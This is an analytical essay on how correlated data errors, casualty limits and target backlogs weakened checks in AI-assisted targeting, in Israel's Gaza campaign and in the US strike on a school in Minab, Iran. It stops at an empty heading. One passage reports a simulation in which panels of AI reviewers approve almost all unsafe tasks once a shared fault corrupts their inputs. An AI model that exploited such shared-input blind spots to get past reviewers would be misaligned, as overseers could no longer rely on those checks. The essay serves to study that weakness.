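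Just Security argues that Israel could have observed buildings much more often before bombing them. Gaza is only about 25 miles long, dozens of drones watch its densely populated towns, and, according to the article, the army can observe any building there within minutes. The number of targets makes this harder. At the early pace of about 440 a day, observing each for an hour would keep 18 drones in the air around the clock, making them unavailable to protect ground troops or look for rocket launchers. But many targets weren't family homes, and the army could have chosen to bomb fewer houses, which would have left more time to observe each one.

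The best argument for the statistical method is that a rough estimate may be better than none, particularly in the first days of a war. Just Security accepts that statistics can sometimes beat conventional intelligence, and cites Allied estimates of German tank production in the Second World War. Mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured tanks to estimate production at 246 a month, while conventional intelligence had put it at 1,400. German records later showed that the true figure was 245. But the mathematicians were estimating a national total, and their method could not have shown how many tanks were in a particular place. Their task was more like estimating the population of a sector than the number of civilians in one building.

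One of the officers told +972 Magazine that the army knew the model could make such errors but adopted it anyway because it was faster. RUSI similarly concluded that Israel's use of AI tools in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy.

### How the estimate met the limit

Officers compared the estimate with a civilian casualty limit. The New York Times described four levels of permitted risk in the Israeli military: no civilians, up to five, up to 10 and up to 20. Immediately after the October 7 attack, the army authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in strikes on a wide range of targets, according to a Reuters report in The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*.

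In November 2023 the army halved the limit to 10 civilians for strikes on junior militants who posed no immediate threat, the New York Times reported, and by late January 2024 it had tightened the rules again.

The officers quoted by +972 Magazine gave different numbers. One said the limit for junior militants was up to 20 in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. The officer it calls B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, then dropped to five, then rose again. Fifteen isn't one of the four levels, and an early drop to five is hard to reconcile with a standard of 20 that lasted until November. Different units or types of target may have had different limits, or the officers may have misremembered. In both accounts, the limit was high at the start and commanders changed it more than once.

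B. also said that in the first week, officers "didn't really count people" in the houses they bombed. He said that when the limit fell to five, attacks became very difficult because officers could not strike a house if the whole family was at home.

The army accepted far more civilian deaths when the target was a senior commander. B. said officers expected to kill more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion commander on December 2, 2023. Another officer said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths in an attack on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's Central Gaza Brigade. US limits in the campaign against the Islamic State group were much stricter, at least officially. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to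 kill 15 civilians.

Applying the different limits to the Malaka house shows how the formula and the rules worked together. The first three rows use the formula, and the last uses the number of people actually there.

| Phone use compared with prewar | People in the house | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | Over | Over | Within |
| 50% | 8 | Over | Within | Within |
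| 20% | 3.2 | Within | Within | Within |
| Actual occupancy | 52 | Over | Over | Over |

With a limit of 20 deaths, any home with 20 or fewer prewar residents falls within the limit as long as phone use is no higher than before the war. For most ordinary family homes in October 2023, the decision to allow 20 deaths therefore mattered more than the software did. Even if officers had correctly counted 10 people in a house, they could have bombed it without asking a superior.

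The formula mattered more for large buildings and as the limit fell. With a limit of 20 and a ratio of 20 percent, an officer could approve a strike on a building with 100 prewar residents, because the estimate would be 20. With a limit of five and the same ratio, the largest building an officer could approve would have had 25 prewar residents. If phones had gone dead but nobody had left, all 25 could still be inside. A stricter limit therefore protected civilians less than it seemed to, because officers applied it to estimates that could be several times too low.

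A correct count would have made the most difference for crowded houses. A count of 52 for the Malaka house would have exceeded all four levels, so a more senior officer would have had to decide whether to strike. That officer might have approved the strike anyway, as senior officers reportedly did for important commanders, but would at least have known roughly how many people were likely to die.

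### The warnings and the military's reply

The New York Times reported that US officers and Israeli air force analysts warned that the model was unreliable. Just Security describes repeated warnings to senior Israeli officials that the method was inherently inaccurate. These warnings carry more weight than outside criticism because the analysts worked for the service that was dropping the bombs and the Americans had years of experience with their own estimates. The army could have tested the warnings by comparing a sample of estimates with the number of people killed, but it seldom counted the dead after a strike.

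The military told the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used methods that comply with the law, according to JTA. It also said that Hamas embeds itself among civilians. In its reply to +972 Magazine, the military denied much of what the officers had said. It said that it assesses each target individually for military advantage and expected civilian harm, and does not attack when the expected harm is excessive.

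The point about Hamas helps explain why civilians are hard to count, since fighters who live among families make observation both more necessary and more difficult, but it doesn't make a sector average any more accurate. The claim of individual assessment could also be literally true even if the officers' account is right, because an officer can open a separate file for every house, enter its own list of residents, and still multiply that number by a ratio for the whole neighbourhood.

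## How shared data weakens the second check

In slower campaigns, counting the people in a house could expose a mistaken target, even though the analyst doing the count had no duty to look for one. Suppose a file lists a house as a militant's home, and an analyst watches it by drone for an afternoon to count his family. She sees only an elderly couple. She is only required to report that two people are there, but she now has a reason to ask whether the address is right. An analyst who counts people entering a supposed barracks and sees children with schoolbags has an even stronger reason to question the target.

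This works because the drone footage doesn't come from the file. If the analyst had looked up the household in the records that supplied the address, she would have got a number but seen no contradiction. A shared-source error is a single fault in shared data that makes several calculations wrong. It is hard to notice because the wrong results agree, and people tend to treat agreement as confirmation.

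In Gaza, choosing a target and counting civilians could both rely on the same home address, the same phone network, and the same label that made a person or building a target. Officers have told journalists how addresses and phones were used. The effect of the label is an inference from how civilian counts work, and no officer has reported a case of it.

### The home address

*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), the New York Times investigation that described the phone-based civilian estimate, also explained how officers found people. Israel had long kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and home addresses, including one called Lavender, according to 16 soldiers and officials. In one common method, software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the software flagged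 and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to find out whether he was a wanted man.

The address also determined which household the army counted, since the estimate started from the building's prewar residents. If the address was wrong, the software counted the wrong household, and the estimate still looked normal.

For example, a militant moves out of a house in 2021 and a teacher's family of eight moves in, but the militant's record still gives the old address. Half of the neighbourhood has left, so the estimate is four civilians, well under a limit of 20. That may be the correct number of people at home, but it doesn't show whether the militant still lives there.

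Six officers told the Times that the databases sometimes contained outdated information, which made officers more likely to mistake a civilian for a combatant. Nobody has reported whether the militant's address and the list of residents came from the same register. If they came from separate registers maintained by different staff, the absence of the militant's name from the list of residents at his supposed address could be a useful warning. Neither the Times nor +972 Magazine describes a check for such discrepancies.

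The civilian estimate also cannot show that the target has gone out, because it would be the same with or without him. Three intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had witnessed an incident in which the army bombed a family's home and later found that the target was not inside.

### The phone network

According to Human Rights Watch, "Where's Daddy?" and the evacuation map both rely on mobile phone locations. Both treat a phone as a stand-in for a person. When a militant gives his phone to his brother, the software tracks the brother to his home instead. The officer B. told +972 Magazine that this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. A count of active phones in the neighbourhood can't show that the phone has changed hands, because it is active whoever is carrying it.

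Position errors can also affect both calculations. If the network places phones one street away from where they really are, it may show a wanted man at home when he is visiting a neighbour, and it may miscount the people remaining in each area.

If a power cut takes down the whole phone network, the army can't track the wanted man either, so the outage should prevent strikes that depend on his phone. A partial failure is more dangerous. If most people in a sector have flat batteries but the wanted man has a generator, the software locates him at home and counts nearly all his neighbours as having left, because their phones are off.

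The army can strike fixed sites even in a total outage, since it needs no phone signal to find them. The military destroyed the Malaka house while the network was down, and told the Times that it was aiming at a tunnel. In an outage, tracing residents' phones one by one fails at the same time and in the same direction as the sector formula, so it is not an independent check on the formula.

The phone map may have affected the choice of bomb too. Human Rights Watch notes that Israeli officers told journalists the map helped them decide what the military could do in an area and which types of weapons to use. A falsely low reading could encourage officers to use a heavier bomb and lead them to underestimate how many people it would kill.

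There is good evidence that both tools use phone locations, but the claim that one fault corrupted both the tracking and the count in a particular strike is an inference. Human Rights Watch could not establish how far officers combined these tools with other intelligence.

### The label

A civilian casualty estimate leaves out anyone the army regards as a militant. One officer, A., described the result to +972 Magazine as one Hamas operative plus 10 civilians. If the supposed operative is actually a civilian, the correct civilian count is 11.

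An error of one person in the civilian estimate seldom matters, but the software may wrongly label several people in the same household as militants. Lavender reportedly flagged some militants' relatives by mistake, so wrong labels probably cluster in families. If the software wrongly labels a father and his two adult sons in a house of 12 civilians, the estimate is nine civilians, which is within a limit of 10 even though the correct count is 12. The strike would also bring no military advantage, because there is no militant in the house.

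The effect could be much larger for buildings. If the database lists a school as a barracks, US planners relying on their standard occupancy table would use the density for a barracks and count the people inside as soldiers. The civilian estimate might then be close to zero for a building with 200 children in it. The wrong label would make the school look like a lawful target and would also prevent the high casualty estimate that should have sent the decision to a more senior officer.

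US forces killed at least 157 people when they bombed a school in Minab, Iran, and press reports attribute the strike to an outdated database record. Four and a half months later, the Pentagon had issued no official statement, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). Outsiders therefore don't know what civilian casualty estimate accompanied the strike or whether the outdated record affected that estimate.

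Some software is meant to catch such mistakes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a program that checks the area around a proposed target against the global No Strike List and any other datasets the commander chooses. If the school is on that list, the program should find it even though the target database calls it a barracks. But if staff compiled the list and the target database from the same old survey of the site, the error that made the school a target will also have kept it off the list.

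### What a second check is worth

A short formula gives the cost of this overlap. Suppose two checks each miss a share *p* of targeting errors. The correlation between their misses is ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same errors. The share that gets past both is:

joint misses = p² + ρp(1 − p)

One way to derive the formula is to suppose that both checks rely on the same record with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. With a shared record they succeed or fail together, so both miss a share *p*, while independent checks both miss a share *p*². Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives ρp + (1 − ρ)p², which is the same formula rearranged. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026), a paper on computing with faulty hardware, uses a similar mixture to model duplicated components that can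 suffer the same fault.

With *p* at 10 percent and 1,000 targeting errors, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Missed by the first check | Of those, caught by the second | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many errors get through as with independent checks, although two checks appear in the paperwork either way. Better software can compensate only if it improves greatly. To get back to 10 joint misses at that correlation, each check would have to miss about 2 percent of errors instead of 10 percent.

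The 10 percent figure is invented, and no military has published a correlation for its own system. The figure also overstates how well the civilian casualty estimate catches wrong identifications. Nobody designed the estimate to test identifications, and it would miss most wrong ones even if it used entirely separate data.

### Common-cause failure

Safety engineers call the underlying problem common-cause failure. If two cooling pumps share a power supply, one outage can stop both. The usual remedy is diversity, which means using backups different enough that one fault is unlikely to disable them all. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes on self-driving vehicles, identifies the correlation between failures as the key factor in how much such diversity helps.

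Checks on data can look diverse when they are not. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a program that compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit and counted seven kinds of discrepancy between them. It made each count twice, once directly from the source files and once, in a different programming language, by querying a database built from those files. The two methods agreed on all seven counts, but three were wrong. The program reported that the catalogues disagreed about whether 932 objects were still in orbit, but the best later figure was 220.

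The large error came from a list of status codes meaning "gone" that both methods used. The program treated any object whose code was not on the list as still in orbit. One catalogue ended its record of the Gemini 8 spacecraft when it docked with another vehicle, while the other recorded its landing. Both records were correct, but the program counted a disagreement. The Gaza formula has a similar default, because it treats a phone that the towers can't detect as a resident who has left.

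Rovai's first correction was also wrong. It reduced the figure to 261, but 42 of those were still false disagreements, which he found by checking a file of later events that the program had never read. A separate validation program had added up the same items from the same database, so its total of 3,564 matched the sum of six of the counts and only seemed to confirm the original figures.

Rovai also asked three language models to write an independent second check. Of 75 attempts, 72 reproduced the wrong count. This is a single case from astronomy, and he doesn't claim that it shows how often such checks fail. But it shows that a program can repeat a calculation in a different way without checking what its inputs mean.

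Adding more approvers has the same limitation if they all see the same information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated panels of three AI reviewers in which two votes decided the outcome. When a common fault corrupted what the reviewers observed, the panel's failure rate on unsafe tasks rose from 0.4 to 99.6 percent. A common fault in the information they retrieved raised it from 0.7 to 96.7 percent. The simulation introduced these faults deliberately, so it doesn't show how often they occur in practice.

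### How a limit selects underestimates

A civilian casualty limit creates a second problem, even when the errors in the estimates are random. Officers strike the buildings whose estimates fall under the limit, and a building is more likely to fall under it if its estimate is too low.

Suppose a target list contains 1,000 buildings. Half of them hold 10 civilians and half hold 40, and a strike kills everyone inside. The casualty estimate is half the true number in a quarter of cases, correct in half, and double in a quarter. The limit is 20 civilian deaths per strike.

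| Civilians inside | Estimate | Buildings | Within the limit? | Expected deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 125 | Yes | 625 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 10 | 250 | Yes | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 20 | 125 | Yes | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 40 | 20 | 125 | Yes | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| 40 | 40 | 250 | No | | |
| 40 | 80 | 125 | No | | |
| **Approved** | | **625** | | **8,125** | **10,000** |

Officers approve 625 strikes and expect 8,125 deaths, but 10,000 people die. Half of them die in 125 strikes that each kill twice as many people as the limit allows.

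A test on all 1,000 buildings would show the method to be slightly cautious, since its estimates total 28,125 civilians and the buildings hold 25,000. The estimates are too low overall only for the approved buildings, because the limit lets through every underestimate and blocks many of the estimates that are correct or too high. To detect the problem, an army would have to compare estimates with deaths in the strikes it carried out.

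The example also separates the effect of bad estimates from the effect of a permissive rule. With perfect estimates and the same limit of 20, officers would approve strikes on only the 500 smaller buildings, and those strikes would kill 5,000 people. The rule allows those deaths, and the estimation errors add the other 5,000.

The same bias would affect a cap on the daily total. Kingsley reported that on October 8, 2023, the Israeli high command allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and that it removed this cap two days later. If the estimates behind such a cap were off by as much as those in the example, strikes expected to kill 500 civilians would kill about 615.

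Shared data makes the selection worse. In the example, each building's error is separate, so some estimates are too high and the limit blocks those buildings. If a power cut instead halves the estimate for every building in the area, all 1,000 pass, including the 500 that hold 40 people. Officers would then expect 12,500 deaths, but 25,000 people would die.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average. The top option often ranks first partly because of a favourable error. The effect grows with the number of options. According to figures in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, if the options are equally good, the winner's estimate is too high on average by about 0.85 standard deviations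 with three options and about two with 30.

Applying a casualty limit is less selective than choosing the lowest estimate, because officers strike every target under the limit. A reader of the statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) made a closer comparison, pointing out that a contractor who wins a job with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost.

Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of their simulation results, but disappointment still shrank as the true values of the options moved further apart. The same is true of the buildings. If the crowded ones held 100 people instead of 40, even a halved estimate would be 50, and none would pass. Errors of a factor of two let through only buildings somewhat above the limit, but errors as large as the one the formula would have made for the Malaka house let through buildings far above it.

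Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate for the errors such estimates usually contain. In the example, an estimate of 20 comes equally often from a building with 10 people and a building with 40. An officer who knew this would treat the estimate as 25 and refer the strike upward. That would leave 375 approved strikes and 3,750 deaths, and no approved strike would exceed the limit. Lowering the limit to 10 would give the same result without any statistics. The adjustment also has a military drawback, because it holds back 125 strikes that really were within the limit. It also requires records of past errors, which the Israeli army mostly didn't collect.

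Testing the software in advance may not solve the problem. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied the use of one predictive model both to choose a policy and to evaluate it. They simulated the assignment of refugees to cities under conditions where no method could do better than random assignment. The standard evaluation still showed employment gains of about 60 percent. A model can be accurate on test data and still produce this result, because selection favors the cases in which the model is too optimistic. Training separate models on separate halves of the data, which many researchers regard as a cure, did not reliably remove the bias.

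Refugee placement is very different from bombing, and these researchers' criticism does not exactly describe an army that uses one program to find people and another to count them. The comparison is closest when both programs use data from the same phones and registers.

### Why a long list makes it worse

When officers have a short list, rejecting a target leaves them few others, so they may watch the building for longer, look for a smaller bomb, or wait until the family has gone out. With a long list they can take the next name. An officer called C. told +972 Magazine that if a strike on a junior militant fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", because another 36,000 were waiting.

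Suppose the air force in the example has enough aircraft for 1,000 strikes. A list of 1,000 buildings yields only 625 approved ones, and the remaining aircraft stay on the ground or do other work. With an unlimited list of similar buildings, officers replace each rejected one until they have approved 1,000, which takes 1,600 candidates. The number of strikes that break the limit rises from 125 to 200, and deaths rise from 10,000 to 16,000. The limit still saves lives, since 1,000 strikes without it would kill 25,000 people, but it no longer reduces the number of strikes.

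Continuous tracking may also give a rejected building more chances to pass. If a house with 40 people gets a fresh estimate on each of four nights, and each estimate has a one-in-four chance of being half the true number, there is a 68 percent chance that at least one falls within the limit. None of the officers described rerunning estimates for this purpose. But tracking programs sent an alert whenever a listed man seemed to come home, so the same house could come up repeatedly.

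Officers described pressure to produce targets. Eleven officers and officials told the Times the air force went through much of its prewar list within days, and five said superiors encouraged many officers to propose a certain number of targets each day.

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, gives a general explanation of why such processes go wrong. The book grew out of his work on the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack for anyone to stop and few substitutes when a part fails. A university is loosely coupled, because a lecturer can postpone a class or teach it in another room. He expected serious accidents in tightly coupled systems that are also complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways the operators did not plan and cannot easily see. One such interaction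 occurs when an outdated address both misdirects a strike and causes the casualty estimate to count the wrong family.

The early bombing of junior militants in Gaza seems to fit Perrow's description of tight coupling. B. said that a marked man became a target as soon as he was at home, and that at 5 a.m. the air force would bomb all the houses officers had marked. According to the magazine's sources, a fixed civilian limit also saved time. It replaced a judgment about each strike with a comparison of two numbers. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that friction in the targeting process is useful because it gives people room to doubt and verify.

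Perrow's account doesn't fit perfectly. A nuclear operator facing a runaway reaction has no time for a second look, but hours often passed between the estimate and the strike, so another person could usually have looked again. The army reportedly used that time to work on other targets instead.

### When combining sources does reduce error

The Israeli military told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by NZ Herald, that its targeting process becomes more accurate as it gets better at combining separate pieces of information. It added that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage.

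Checking a target against several sources reduces errors if the sources fail independently. Suppose a phone record, an informant and a drone each independently identify a man's house wrongly 10 percent of the time, and officers act only when at least two agree. They will act on the wrong house in at most 28 of every 1,000 cases, compared with 100 if they relied on one source. Requiring all three to agree lowers the maximum to one in 1,000.

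These gains depend on the sources making errors independently. If the informant's handler and the drone crew both got the address from the phone record, all three will be wrong whenever the record is wrong, and the number of wrong identifications goes back up to 100. Several intelligence reports that name the same building count as one source if the address in all of them came from the same register. Software that gathers more of these reports can then raise confidence in the identification without making it more accurate.

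Even partial separation can be useful. In a NASA-funded experiment from the 1980s on missile-detection programs, discussed in the technical notes on self-driving vehicles, using diverse programs reduced the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. Work from that period also showed, as Rovai points out, that separately written programs do not fail independently, because some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

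Drones and phones would work well together for counting civilians, because a drone can still film during a power cut and people who stay indoors may still have their phones on. They work less well together if someone has already told the drone operator that the building is a barracks, since the operator may then take any men in the courtyard for soldiers.

Two checks can be partly independent even if they use the same phone. Three officers said that in the most rigorous version of the Israeli process, intelligence staff hacked a target's phone and listened to the conversations around it to find out whom he was with. If he had given the phone to his brother, they would have had a good chance of hearing an unfamiliar voice. A location reading from the same phone could not have revealed that someone else was carrying it.

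Units also differed in what they accepted as confirmation that a man was a militant. Some officers told the Times they confirmed a man only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, a check that could contradict his entry in the database. Three officers said an entry in Lavender was enough in other units. In those units, the same record served as both accusation and confirmation, so the correlation between the two was 1. The military denies that this was its policy and says superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

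Independent evidence about civilians seems to have been scarce. Just Security concluded that it was exceptionally rare for the army to use other intelligence to establish whether civilians were present at the time of a strike. The air force was supposed to recheck the estimates but didn't always do so, according to the Times. Air force analysts urged colleagues throughout November and December 2023 to use drones more to look for civilians, but internal military assessments recorded little or no action for at least several weeks.

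## How old information passes through a fast process

A civilian casualty estimate can be out of date by the time the bomb falls. In Gaza, hours often passed between the last check and the strike. An estimate can also start from a record that nobody has corrected for years. When US forces bombed the school in Minab, their main database still listed it as a naval facility, about a decade after a wall had separated it from the base next door. These problems need different remedies, because striking sooner after a check makes it less likely that a family has moved in the meantime but doesn't correct a record that was already wrong.

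### Hours between the check and the strike

If Israeli officers marked a house at 10 p.m. for the 5 a.m. bombing that the officer B. described, the strike would come seven hours later. Another officer told +972 Magazine that a man might be at home in the evening and then sleep somewhere else, perhaps underground, without the officers knowing. Officers sometimes checked his location again before the strike, but at other times they relied on his having been at home in the last few hours.

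The New York Times investigation of December 2024 described the same gaps. In one case from November 2023, the air force struck seven hours after the last check, killed two women and missed its target.

During such a wait, the target may leave, other people may arrive and make the estimate too low, or the family may flee before the bomb falls and make it too high. A last look at the house could reveal any of these changes, but the air force did not always recheck.

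### How a backlog lengthens the wait

Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues, links the length of a queue to the time spent in it. If arrivals and departures balance over the long run, the average number waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. Suppose 700 approved targets are waiting and the air force strikes 100 an hour:

average wait = 700 ÷ 100 = 7 hours

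These numbers are invented, and 100 an hour is well above the 36 an hour that Israel averaged in the first 100 hours of the war. At 36 an hour, a queue of 252 targets would produce the same wait. The 37,000 names attributed to Lavender were not a queue of this kind, because officers still had to locate a man before they could approve a strike on his house.

Next, suppose that something important changes in each household at a rate of 0.1 an hour, or once every ten hours on average. A cousin arrives, for example, or the target goes out. If such changes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one during the wait is:

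1 − e^(−0.1 × 7) = 1 − e^(−0.7) ≈ 50 percent

Nobody has published the real rate for Gaza. With one change every 50 hours, the chance of a change during a seven-hour wait would be 13 percent. The calculation assumes a constant rate, but the real rate presumably falls while people sleep and jumps after an evacuation order. It also assumes that every target waits exactly seven hours. If half waited one hour and half waited 13, with one change every 10 hours, the average chance of a change would be about 41 percent, but it would be 73 percent for the houses that waited 13 hours.

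Generating targets faster lengthens the wait between approval and strike unless the later steps speed up too. Suppose new software raises approvals from 100 to 120 an hour while the air force still strikes 100. The queue grows by 20 targets an hour, and each new target joins the back of it.

| Hours since approvals rose | Targets waiting | Wait for a new target | Chance that the household changes |
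|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 7 hours | 50% |
| 10 | 900 | 9 hours | 59% |
| 24 | 1,180 | 11.8 hours | 69% |
| 48 | 1,660 | 16.6 hours | 81% |

The queue can also form before anyone approves a strike. If software proposes targets faster than analysts can check the files, the intelligence ages while the files wait.

More aircraft would shorten the wait, but more strikes could hit changed households if checking doesn't keep up. Suppose officers can recheck 50 houses an hour just before the bombs fall. At 100 strikes an hour, the other 50 go ahead on information that is seven hours old, and about 25 of them hit a household that has changed. If the air force doubles its pace to 200 strikes an hour with the same 700 targets waiting, the wait falls to 3.5 hours and the chance that a household has changed falls to 30 percent. But 150 strikes an hour now go ahead without this last check, and about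 44 of them hit a changed household. The share of all strikes that hit a changed household falls slightly, from 25 to 22 percent, while the number rises by three quarters.

No one has reported that a backlog caused the seven-hour gap in November 2023. The air force may have been waiting for an aircraft, better weather or a scheduled bombing time. An army can also keep its queue short by discarding old targets.

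### Records that stay wrong for years

In the queue example, the information's age is counted from when someone checks the house. A database record may go years without a check, depending on how many records analysts have to maintain and how many they can refresh each year. A team with 5,000 records that can refresh 1,000 a year needs five years to get through them all. In practice, analysts return to the important records first, and the others go much longer between checks.

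*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives examples of outdated targeting data. In the mid-2010s, some US data for places such as Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, the intelligence agencies began to correct several thousand outdated targets in North Korea. Updating the critical information took more than a year, even with new satellite images.

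Even slow change matters over such periods. If 1 percent of fixed sites changed use each year (an invented rate), nearly 10 percent of the records that nobody updated for a decade would be wrong, or about 95 on a list of 1,000 sites. Many of the changes would put no civilians at risk (an army might abandon a depot, for instance), but some of the sites could by then be clinics, flats or schools.

### How a naval building became a school

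The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been inside the military compound. According to Military Times, Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating the two to between 2013 and 2016.

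Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues at the New York Times found the same dates. Their article, *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, says satellite images also showed that the watchtowers near the building were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Officials could not tell the journalists exactly when the school had opened on the site.

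All of this was public. Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media. It also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official targeting database, and the information never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none of them updated the database either. The New York Times had earlier reported that an analyst noticed the building looked like a school and told one other person.

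The Times also reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which in February 2026 means pictures from about 2019. But a commercial image from 2018 already shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. If the military's pictures were equally clear, their age can't fully explain the mistake, because a 2019 image should have shown a school to anyone checking whether the navy still used the building. Albergotti's sources suggest that few people would have checked, because reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare newer images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

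### MIDB and MARS

The uncorrected record was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, is responsible for it. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that current US targeting doctrine treats MIDB as the authoritative store of general military intelligence for the whole world. The database holds the national target lists, no-strike lists, and basic information about installations, forces and population concentrations.

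One missed update in MIDB could therefore put the same error into both lists. No report says whether the Minab school was on the no-strike list.

At least two of the systems in which analysts record remarks about imagery have historically had no link to MIDB. The analyst in 2019 could therefore notice the change and write it down without altering the record that target planners would use, because someone still had to transfer the information to MIDB.

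The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and was "unable to meet current needs". Its planned successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), will automate more of the work. The military now uses both, but the move to MARS is years behind schedule and authoritative targeting data still comes from MIDB. When Bloomberg asked about the delays and the mislabelled school, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly and said the agency's analysts draw on all intelligence sources.

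MARS might have helped if it had connected the 2019 remark to the official record, but not if engineers had just copied the old entry into the new database. Even with faster links between databases, a person or program still has to decide when an analyst's remark is strong enough to overturn an official classification.

### The last days of February 2026

According to The New Indian Express, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and planners had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Bloomberg's most detailed account of what followed, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), ran in the Los Angeles Times in September. It relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

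US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign, wanted to cripple the IRGC's navy on the first day. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven, the targeting platform, under its old classification as an IRGC facility. Maven listed it among the recommended targets for that day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists and checking them against the operation's aims. With Maven, Centcom's staff did much of this in several minutes.

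Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, summarises a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts that prompted users to re-verify old records, but commanders set them aside to move quickly. Much of the intelligence on the opening targets was more than ten years old, because analysts had started with mobile and higher-threat sites, left fixed ones until later, and not managed to update every record in time.

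That order makes sense for finding targets, since missile launchers move and naval bases don't. But a fixed building can still change its use. The alerts may also have been too common to help much. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning about old data, a commander could not tell from the warning which of them was a school.

There were other chances to catch the mistake. Vetting by intelligence agencies was optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Centcom did vet targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether commanders started the optional process. According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and can ask for software to compare old and new images. His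 sources did not know whether anyone had done so for Minab.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not review the site, after deep staff cuts and a decision to leave them out of the planning. Officials were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts. According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage.

A brief second look was probably feasible, and an hour would have been enough to find the school's website. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 25 analysts five eight-hour days. Barnes and colleagues report that the DIA and the satellite imagery agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. Many of them had other urgent work, and a thorough check with fresh images takes far longer than an hour, as the North Korean effort showed.

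### The strike

February 28 was a Saturday, the first day of the Iranian school week, and the children were in class. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. The provincial governor put the time at around 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency, puts it at about 11:15.

Accounts also differ on the time between the explosions. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview about an investigation by Drop Site News, the journalist Jeremy Scahill says that a preschool teacher nearby told her class to get under their desks after the first explosion, and that another quickly followed. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* refers to two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. The dead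 included seven parents who were trying to get their children out, which suggests that families had some warning. The parents might have come because of the first explosion at the school or because of attacks on the base next door.

If the planners had known that the building was a school, they would have had to take it off the list. Even if they had only suspected it, they could have struck at night, when the classrooms would presumably have been empty. They had no reason to do either, because the record described a naval facility.

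### The inquiries

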